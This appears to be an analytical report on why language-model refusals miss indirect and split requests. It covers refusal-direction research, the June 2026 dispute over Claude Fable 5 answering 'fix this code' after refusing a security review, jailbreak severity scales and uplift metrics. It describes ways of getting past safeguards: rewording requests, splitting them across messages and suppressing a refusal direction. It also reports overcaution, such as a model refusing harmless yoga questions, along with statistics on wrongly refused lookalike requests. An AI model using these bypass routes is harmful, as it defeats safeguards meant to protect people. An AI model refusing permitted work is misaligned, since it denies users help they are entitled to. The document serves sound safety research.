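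Shallow alignment probably matters for requests whose results contain the information, such as the letter from the narrator. A model that answers without reasoning first chooses its opening words before it has written any of the letter. If its refusals depend on those words, they depend on what the request looks like. Qi and colleagues tested direct requests, so this is an inference from how such models produce text.

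In the other paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found one direction with strong control over refusal in each of 13 open chat models. A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of change across that list. Suppressing this direction made models far less likely to refuse harmful requests. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Refusal in these models could therefore change while the request and its purpose stayed the same.

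Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, treat the single direction as an approximation and cite several studies that suggest there is more than one, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They also found that the direction depends on the training method. In all three models they studied, the directions from plain fine-tuning and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from training on written reasoning.

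### How much of this applies to indirect and split requests

None of these studies tested a request that points to an item by number, and the explanation doesn't firmly predict whether a chat model would refuse one. "Tell me more about the third" resembles very few harmful training requests, which suggests it would often escape refusal. But the model's input also includes the list, and alarming words there could make a refusal more likely. The mixed results of the *CoSafe* study are consistent with this uncertainty.

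For tasks whose results contain the information, the link is also mostly inferred. Measurements show only that models refuse harmless requests less often as the requests move away from the content of the training data. If harmful requests follow the same pattern, models should refuse a request for a letter less often than a direct question about the culprit. The formula in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* suggests the same, since training on x has little effect on a prompt that has little in common with x. The paper uses the formula to explain why refusal spreads among similar harmful prompts and from them to harmless lookalikes, so using it to explain why some harmful requests escape refusal is an inference.

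This explanation matters much less for split requests. A question about who had keys to the lamp room gives no sign of the reader's goal, so even a model that judged purpose perfectly from each message would answer it. If the reader asks all the questions in one conversation, the model has the context it needs to connect them but fails to use it. If the reader asks them in separate conversations and the service keeps no memory between them, the model lacks that context, and training its refusals can't supply it.

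### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some developers train them to consult a safety policy while reasoning. Such a model could work out that "the third" refers to the culprit, or what the narrator's letter would have to contain. This is a serious objection to the explanation, since much of the evidence so far comes from models that answer immediately.

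OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about policy in this way. But Yuan and colleagues show o3 answering one technical request in full and refusing another that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious terms. In its reasoning for the refused request, o3 discussed the policy and concluded that it had to refuse. In the excerpt for the other request, it treated the matter as a calculation and didn't mention the policy. Training a model to reason about policy helps little if the wording of a request decides whether it does so. However, Yuan and colleagues chose this pair of prompts as an illustration, and one pair can't show how often this happens.

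To fix this, they rewarded models for the safety of the finished answer. They compared two models that differed only in safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on the safety of its answers was safer on dual-use prompts than the one trained to refuse, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. Like a classifier that checks answers, this approach should help more with the narrator's letter than with a split request.

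Reasoning models also vary widely in how they treat harmless requests that look harmful. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 such prompts. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 87.5% of them, while OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ had full-compliance rates well below the average for non-reasoning models.

High compliance with harmless requests doesn't prove good judgement. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on general reasoning examples. It then gave a useful response to 97% of the harmless prompts, but a safe response to only 17% of a standard set of harmful ones. When they added about 1,300 examples that reasoned explicitly about the safe and unsafe readings of a request, both figures rose to 100%. The result on harmless prompts probably makes the model look better than it is, because those prompts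 came from the same process as the training examples, but the harmful set was separate. The model became careful only after training on examples of reasoning about context.

Nguyen and colleagues make the most direct comparison. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters in three ways: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, and a form of preference training. The table gives the share of harmless lookalikes each model refused and the share of 2,000 disguised harmful requests it answered harmfully.

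| Model | Training | Harmless lookalikes refused | Disguised harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 59.6% | 47.8% |
| | With reasoning | 42.8% | 45.3% |
| | Preference | 34.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Plain | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| | With reasoning | 0.8% | 38.6% |
| | Preference | 31.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Plain | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| | With reasoning | 24.0% | 36.6% |
| | Preference | 32.0% | 18.8% |

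Reasoning reduced wrong refusals in all three models and almost eliminated them in Gemma. It helped far less with the disguised harmful requests, where the rates fell slightly in two models and rose slightly in the third. On a different set that mixed plain and disguised requests, the gain was much larger, with Llama's rate falling from 34.3% to 6.7%. The objection is therefore partly right, because training with reasoning helps a model recognise that an alarming request is harmless, but whether it helps the model recognise a disguised harmful request depends on the test.

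Preference training did best on the disguised requests, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because it used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while the other two methods used 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them ordinary. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for refusal that doesn't depend on a few parts of the network, leaves general ability intact and can be corrected by developers with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on current training methods alone, especially where security is at stake.

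Tests on small models can't show how the best current ones behave, and there is less evidence on larger models. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 tasks. Each task had a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, with four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. The paper reports that responses to ambiguous requests often switched between safe and unsafe when only the phrasing changed.

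They also measured how often a model stayed safe on all three versions of a task. This is a stricter test than average safety, since a model that fails one version of every task is safe on 67% of prompts but never on all three versions. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more consistent. Comparisons between particular models need some caution because GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses.

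The type of task also mattered. The models were most consistently safe when a user asked for a plan or procedure, and much less so when the user wanted an explanation or help with something that had gone wrong. Uppaal and colleagues call the latter two indirect forms of assistance, because explaining how something works or why it fails can help someone cause harm without giving them instructions. A request for step-by-step instructions probably also looks more like the requests in refusal training than a question about a fault does, but they didn't test whether that explains the difference.

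## The "fix this code" dispute of June 2026

In June 2026, an indirect request for help with code contributed to the US government's decision to restrict a commercial AI model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but repaired the same code when researchers at Amazon asked it to "fix this code". The people involved disagreed about whether this was a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) and about how much it mattered.

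### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. The company released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used.

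Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing those safeguards within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the security abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

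Accounts of June 12 differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. An export control directive that arrived at 5:21 pm barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon*, calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

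On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. These organisations run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

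The finding may not have been the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. According to the same report, officials lost trust in Anthropic after it gave more organisations access to Mythos. The severity of the government's response is therefore weak evidence of how serious officials thought the finding was.

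### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has said it doesn't share details of its security discussions with governments. The fullest public account of its report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic did choose her to read the report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

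Moussouris describes the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but produced patches when they asked it to "fix this code". Anthropic adds that the model identified a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

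The planted flaws make the result more informative because a model has to find a newly planted flaw for itself, whereas it may have read about a catalogued one during training. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the directive, mentions only a small number of minor flaws that were already known.

Moussouris says Fable 5 refused the review, but a classifier may have blocked it. If the model refused, the case fits the evidence that trained refusals depend heavily on a request's content and wording. If a classifier blocked it, then a separate system built to catch security misuse was just as sensitive to whether the user mentioned looking for flaws.

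### Whether it was a jailbreak

In a later post about its safeguards, Anthropic defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", but asking a model to fix code is not unusual. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes a jailbreak as extra text wrapped around a forbidden request to trick the model into answering. Amazon's researchers instead replaced their first request with a shorter, more ordinary one.

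If a jailbreak is defined only by its result, the case fits better, because Fable 5 revealed under one request what it had withheld under another. But applying that definition requires knowing what Anthropic wanted to prevent. If it wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws like these, the patches were a failure of its safeguards. If it didn't, the mistake was refusing the review, and the second request got the researchers an answer they should have had the first time.

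Anthropic's position lies between the two. It says that Amazon's technique reached only its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. On June 12 it wrote of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and it later placed the jailbreaks reported so far in a "minor" category. Moussouris, Anthropic's most prominent outside defender, rejects the description altogether. She argues that the model is meant to repair code on request, so the researchers hadn't bypassed anything.

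Refusing a security review but allowing a repair can make sense, even when both reveal the same flaw, if attackers make up a larger share of the people who ask for reviews. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who ask for a review plan an attack, but only 5 of every 1,000 who ask for a repair do. Refusing all reviews stops 50 attackers and turns away 950 legitimate users. Refusing repairs as well stops only 5 more attackers and turns away another 995 legitimate users.

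That reasoning fails once attackers know that a repair reveals the same thing as a review. The 50 attackers can then ask for repairs, while the 950 legitimate users who ask for reviews still get refused. By June 15 the press had printed both of the researchers' requests. A developer in this position can answer both kinds of request, find better evidence of who is asking, or refuse more repairs, as Anthropic's new classifier does.

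### The government's case

The best argument for intervening starts from Anthropic's own repeated statements that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the general public. The company also says that Fable 5's safeguards keep it from offering unique offensive abilities, so the case for releasing it depended on those safeguards working. Within two days, researchers had reached a blocked ability with an ordinary request. An official could accept that the flaws in Amazon's tests were minor and still worry about what else a simple request might reach, which nobody could have determined by Friday afternoon.

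CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the UK AI Security Institute had also got past the safeguards in testing. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the flaws before it could patch them, so an attacker could use the same repair request to find flaws in other people's software.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had acted on the finding instead of dismissing it as isolated. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

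Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. If true, this would greatly strengthen the government's case, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

A weakness in the government's case is that it doesn't separate what the underlying model can do from what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. An official told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because they didn't exceed the level set by Mythos. That is a reason to worry about Mythos's abilities reaching the public. To show that "fix this code" released those abilities, the researchers would have had to get something from Fable 5 that less capable models couldn't provide.

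### Narrow, and available elsewhere

Anthropic denies this. In its tests, several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic also argued that the technique unlocked only one kind of behaviour, and that thousands of hours of outside and internal testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It said that if a narrow finding were enough to recall a model, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

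Anthropic's published comparison is a good reply to the harm that Amazon demonstrated, because an attacker who gets from Fable 5 what Haiku 4.5 would have provided anyway is no better off. It is a weaker reply to the harm that officials feared. It covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models can also find, so it doesn't show what Fable 5 would reveal when asked to fix code with much subtler flaws.

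Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security bug. He added that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. He said the White House was alarmed that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable. It can give an attacker a blueprint, but it also helps a security team understand what to protect. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

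Government researchers have since tested the original and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That supports Anthropic's claim that the gap was narrow, but neither side has published the tests, so outsiders can't see how hard the code was.

### Repairing a flaw means finding it

Moussouris's objection would apply even if the technique had worked on harder code. A model can't repair a flaw without finding it, and the repair shows where the flaw was. Defenders need models to repair code, explain why a repair matters and help confirm that it works. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse at defence.

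The new classifier partly tests this prediction. If Anthropic's figure of over 99% is right, a developer can block the technique. But Anthropic concedes that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris says in a follow-up post for Luta Security, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that this is exactly what she had warned about. She was right that blocking the technique would hinder defenders, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much, because it gave no figure for the additional false positives.

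Even a small increase could affect many people, since most coding requests are harmless. The 99% figure doesn't measure this effect. It also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not other requests that lead to the same information.

A block doesn't necessarily keep the information from the user, either. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's tests. For code like that, the main effect may be that a different model answers. The classifier should matter more for harder code, where Fable 5 might find something that Opus 4.8 would miss, but defenders could also lose the most from the switch there.

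Moussouris's argument applies most clearly to open-ended requests. If a user asks for a repair to a flaw they have already identified, the model doesn't reveal anything new about where the flaw is. Anthropic now lists repairs of simple or already identified flaws among the uses it doesn't intend to block. This protects some defensive work, but defenders often ask for help because nobody knows what is wrong with the code.

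Moussouris also draws on her experience with earlier export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list in terms so broad that they covered sharing information about flaws and attacks. She served on the US expert group that later won exemptions for defensive work. The episode shows how a broad rule can obstruct defenders, but it is less useful for judging a classifier, which a developer can adjust without renegotiating an international agreement.

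### The security professionals' letter

On June 14 a group led by Stamos published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, the letter was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" and addressed to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed by that evening. Two days later nearly 150 had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

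The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but not uniquely good, and that security teams already used other models for similar work. Anthropic does not go that far, and says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. The signatories' claim also creates some tension within the letter, because if other models are nearly as good, the controls did little to stop attackers, but defenders also lost less when Fable 5 became unavailable.

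Moussouris said her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence of what working defenders use these models for, but much weaker evidence of what the researchers found. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research, a concern that doesn't depend on the report's details. Other experts feared that, to avoid similar treatment, developers would remove abilities defenders rely on. Anthropic's new classifier is a mild example of this, since the company tightened its safeguards after the controls while maintaining that the technique involved only routine defensive work.

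### Anthropic's severity scale

Part of the difficulty in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that it had been working on with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level. The last column below is an informal reading of the June case, not Anthropic's scoring.

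| Axis | What raises the score | "Fix this code" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets further than existing tools allow | Disputed, but zero if other public models provide the same help |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Worked on several flaws, but unlocked one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models | The request takes no skill, but the remaining effort is less clear |
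| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Public since mid-June |

Capability gain concerns expertise in security, and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A technique scores high on capability gain but low on ease of weaponization if it produces work that would help a top security expert but takes weeks of careful prompting. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs security expertise to tell which results are good.

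Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were three, CJS-4 would be 27 times as serious as CJS-1. Adding scores suits such a scale because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Without this rule, a famous, easy and widely applicable technique would get a high total even if it gained the attacker nothing.

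Assessors can raise the initial level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include the lack of a quick fix and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with other known gaps. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), the company's examples range from a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) to a harmless demonstration of a common website flaw, taken from ordinary tutorials (CJS-0).

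### The same behaviour at two dates

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used component that programs used to record their activity. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds this flaw, and scores the case at different times.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have given an attacker something otherwise unavailable, so its capability gain is high. Today the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. A jailbreak that led a current model to find it would therefore have zero capability gain and get CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

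This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but each rating needs a date. A developer could leave a gap open and its rating could still fall as competitors released better models. An assessor in December 2021 would have had to establish that no existing tool could find the flaw, which is hard because attackers with good private tools don't publish them.

A moving baseline can also hide a growing problem. Suppose five developers release models that can all find a new kind of flaw, and the safeguards on all five fail. If the baseline includes what the other four models provide, each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero, even though attackers can now do something they couldn't do before the models came out. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds, which is useful when deciding what to fix first but doesn't measure the overall danger.

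A jailbreak that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth, even if that flaw affects software all over the world. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the level when a jailbreak reveals a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, as Log4Shell was in 2021.

### What the scale leaves to judgement

On this scale, the June disagreement is about capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right and covers everything the technique could do, the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. If "fix this code" would also have revealed flaws that only Mythos can find, the gain is above zero and the other scores count too. Discoverability would be at its maximum, since the technique is public. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore produce a large difference in the final level. Resolving it would require testing the technique on harder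 code.

CNAS proposed a different set of four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, over a longer conversation or throughout a long task the model carries out on its own. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, although a jailbreak that lasts through a long task can do more damage than one that yields a single answer.

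The two proposals also differ on who should assess jailbreaks. CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. Anthropic proposes a shared standard but doesn't specify who decides when assessors disagree. Developers have an interest in low ratings for their own models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience leading FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. He reports that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards.

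A government assessor would have different incentives, and in June the administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. An assessor independent of both would be easier to trust if it had access to the models and the reports. Without access, it would have to rely on someone else's description, as almost everyone who argued publicly about Amazon's report had to.

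Neither set of axes measures how much blocking a jailbreak would hinder defenders. Two jailbreaks could have the same severity, but a developer might be able to block one with almost no false positives and the other only by refusing many ordinary repair requests. Moussouris's objection is about the effect on defenders, so even a severity rating that everyone accepted wouldn't answer it.

The industry has continued to work on a common standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

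## Measuring the harm in partial answers

A severity scale for jailbreaks rates a technique by what it gets from a model. Split requests are harder to rate because no single answer contains what the developer wanted to withhold. In the library example, the answer about keys to the lamp room clears one of four suspects and leaves the reader with three. Such an answer contributes to harm if it makes the harmful result more likely. To measure that, a researcher has to compare what someone can do with the answer against what they could have done without it, which is the harder of the two to determine.

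### How far an answer shifts a belief

One way to make the comparison is to track how confident the asker becomes in the forbidden conclusion. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call this impermissible information leakage. If the asker gives the conclusion a probability of p₀ before the exchange and p₁ after it, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Here is the calculation for the library's reader, with logarithms to base 2:

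| Answers received | Chance of naming the culprit | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 |
| One | 1/3 | 0.14 |
| Two | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Three | 1 | 2.00 |

The p₁ at the front of the formula stops tiny probabilities from counting as much as large ones. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first gives a leakage of 2.85 and the second only 0.03.

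Unlike the formal definition of a split request, this measure gives partial answers a partial score. It also shows that a partial answer has no fixed amount of harm, because the harm depends on what the reader already knows. The last of the three answers accounts for three quarters of the leakage, whichever answer it is. A reader who has heard from a friend that two suspects are innocent starts at 1/2, and one answer that clears the remaining innocent suspect brings the leakage to 1. The same answer leaks 0.14 when it is the first one given to a reader who knows nothing.

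A developer can't see what a user already believes. Glukhov and colleagues could measure leakage in their experiments because they used multiple-choice questions and had a language model play the asker, which let them compare the probability it gave the correct option before and after the exchange. For real users, they propose limiting the worst-case expected leakage, which is the expected leakage from whichever combination of questions and prior beliefs would leak the most, among the askers the developer wants to guard against.

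The idea comes from data privacy. Researchers showed that combinations of details in a data set could identify people even after their names were removed. The field then moved beyond removing names to limiting how much any release could reveal about one person, usually by adding random noise.

The equivalent for a chat model is to leave some questions unanswered at random. Suppose the worst single answer would leak 1 unit and the developer's limit is 0.1. The assistant can then respond only 10% of the time, and honest users get 10% of the value they would otherwise get. With several questions, the assistant must respond even less often, because the limits on the individual answers add up, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. To keep the total for ten questions at 0.1, the assistant could respond only about 1% of the time, even if that term were zero.

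Glukhov and colleagues also prove, more generally, that under any method that guarantees low leakage, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know is separate from the forbidden conclusion, or if the answers make people more confident in permitted conclusions. Dual-use questions often meet neither condition. But the proof assumes that the guarantee must hold against the worst-case asker, and that the rule for answering depends on the question and not on who is asking. A developer who tolerates some leakage, or who knows something about the user, can let honest users learn more than the theorem suggests.

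### Misuse uplift

Someone who learns a forbidden fact still has to use it, and might have learned it elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore count completed tasks. They imagine a wrongdoer with access to two models. One is capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other answers anything but is much weaker. Misuse uplift is the extra success that the capable model brings:

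Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

T is a set of malicious tasks. The first rate is the share of these tasks that the wrongdoer completes by using the capable model in some way, and the second is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly.

Suppose the weak model completes 50 of 200 tasks (25%), and a wrongdoer who also uses the capable model completes 130 (65%). The uplift is 40 percentage points. If the wrongdoer instead asks the capable model outright and it refuses all but 8 tasks, the success rate is 4% and the uplift is −21 points. In practice there is no uplift, because the wrongdoer would go back to the weak model.

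Brown and colleagues therefore needed questions that weak models couldn't answer. If the weak model in the example had completed 180 of the 200 tasks, even a perfect helper could have added only 10 percentage points. They argue that most existing safety tests have this problem, since an internet search or an unguarded open model can solve them.

The questions also had to be ones that safe models refuse. On one widely used set of questions about hazardous knowledge, two versions of Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9% without refusing. A wrongdoer would have no reason to split those questions up, and a high score on them would not show whether the safeguards worked. Finally, a capable model without safeguards had to be able to answer the questions, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the question was too hard.

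Few questions met all three conditions. Of 4,800 machine-written candidates, 4,042 remained after a check that several capable models agreed on the answer, and a safe model refused 1,227 of those. The final set had 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. Splitting requests raised success on these questions well above the weak model's level, even with several 2025 models that refused most of the questions when asked directly.

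Brown and colleagues used the same material to test monitors, but it has limits as a measure of harm. With 50 questions, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The correct answers are the ones that capable models agreed on, so a mistake they all share would count as correct. Questions were included only if the weak models failed them, so the low baseline describes these questions and not misuse in general. Choosing the right option in a biology test is also very different from carrying out an attack on a computer network.

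The formula's accuracy also depends on its baseline, r_weak. A wrongdoer without the capable model still has search engines, books and perhaps skilled friends, but r_weak doesn't include them. The weak models in this test were Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, and open models have improved greatly since. A set of questions that showed a large uplift in 2025 might show little or none today, so an uplift score needs a date, as a jailbreak's severity rating does.

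### What people achieve with a model

In that test, a language model also stood in for the wrongdoer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that uplift studies should use people, because people notice mistakes and decide what to try next. They recommend comparing three setups: people with only ordinary tools, the model alone, and people working with the model. Without testing the model alone, a researcher can't tell whether people contributed anything or just passed on its output.

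They also prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, rather than as a difference. A rise from 1% to 5% is a difference of 4 percentage points and a ratio of 5, while a rise from 50% to 90% is a difference of 40 points and a ratio of 1.8. The ratio gives more weight to gains by people who could hardly do the task before. The difference is more useful for estimating how many extra attacks would succeed.

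If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, which calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small study, though, this could easily happen by chance. If 5% of people could do a task unaided, all the volunteers in a group of ten would fail about 60% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues list small samples among the faults of existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

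The security experiment in *Beyond Automation* (November 2026) had all three conditions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in systems by trying to break in with the owner's permission. They matched the testers in pairs by experience, and one member of each pair worked with an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours with an identical practice network, most of which was not reachable from outside. Experts then scored the severity of the weaknesses each tester found.

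| | Testers alone | Agent alone (one run) | Testers with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 76 | 65.95 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Found a weakness on an internal system | 3 of 20 | No | 13 of 20 |

The uplift ratio is about 2.5 for the score and 4.3 for reaching the internal systems, so it depends on which outcome the researchers measure. The agent alone outscored the average tester who used it, yet it never got inside the network. Testers often got inside with its help, partly because they redirected it when it spent too long on an unpromising target. Measuring only what a model produces by itself can therefore badly underestimate what someone can do with its partial results.

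The numbers are small. Ignoring the pairing, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of 4.3 is about 1.5 to 13. One failed run also doesn't prove the agent could never get inside alone. The best individual score, 158, came from a tester without a model.

The agent's help was large compared with having no model, but it ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download. Under the definition that Brown and colleagues use, a freely available model belongs in the baseline, so a guarded commercial model would create uplift only by adding something beyond it. The testers were also doing legitimate work, so the figures show what defenders would lose if the model refused, as well as suggesting how much an intruder might gain.

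### Rating a request by its content

Researchers can calculate uplift only across a whole set of tasks, after someone has attempted them. But a chat model or classifier has to judge a request when it arrives. The content-based framework by Linder and colleagues gives policy writers five things to rate at that point.

| Dimension | What experts rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack's work a full answer would do | Almost none to near-full automation |
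| Offensive Risk | How likely and how serious the harm would be | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to expert |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's defences | Negligible to essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often legitimate users ask for this | Extremely rare to extremely common |

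The first dimension comes closest to measuring the harm in partial answers. Checking private code for unused imports contributes almost nothing to an attack. Checking it for common security flaws makes a minimal contribution, since most of the attacker's work would remain. Writing a working attack for any flaw found makes a meaningful contribution. If an answer could serve several kinds of attack, experts rate its contribution to the kind it would help most.

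Security experts developed the five dimensions by looking for counterexamples, pairs of requests with the same ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found a pair, they added or changed a dimension. In one published pair, both requests are for ways to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. The framework rates the Windows request as less risky, less complex and more common among legitimate users.

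A developer needs a policy to turn the ratings into decisions about which requests to allow. The strictest of the three sample policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that it would block much legitimate work. Applied literally, it would also block requests to convert photographs to another format, a task they list as having negligible defensive benefit.

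They told their experts to ignore any purpose stated in a request and rate only its technical substance. To show why, they gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, which included collecting stored credentials and deleting activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, and one opening was openly malicious. All three models refused that version and complied with the other. The experts had judged that the actions would meaningfully help an attacker and offer defenders little, so the models were probably wrong to comply with the second version, not to refuse the first.

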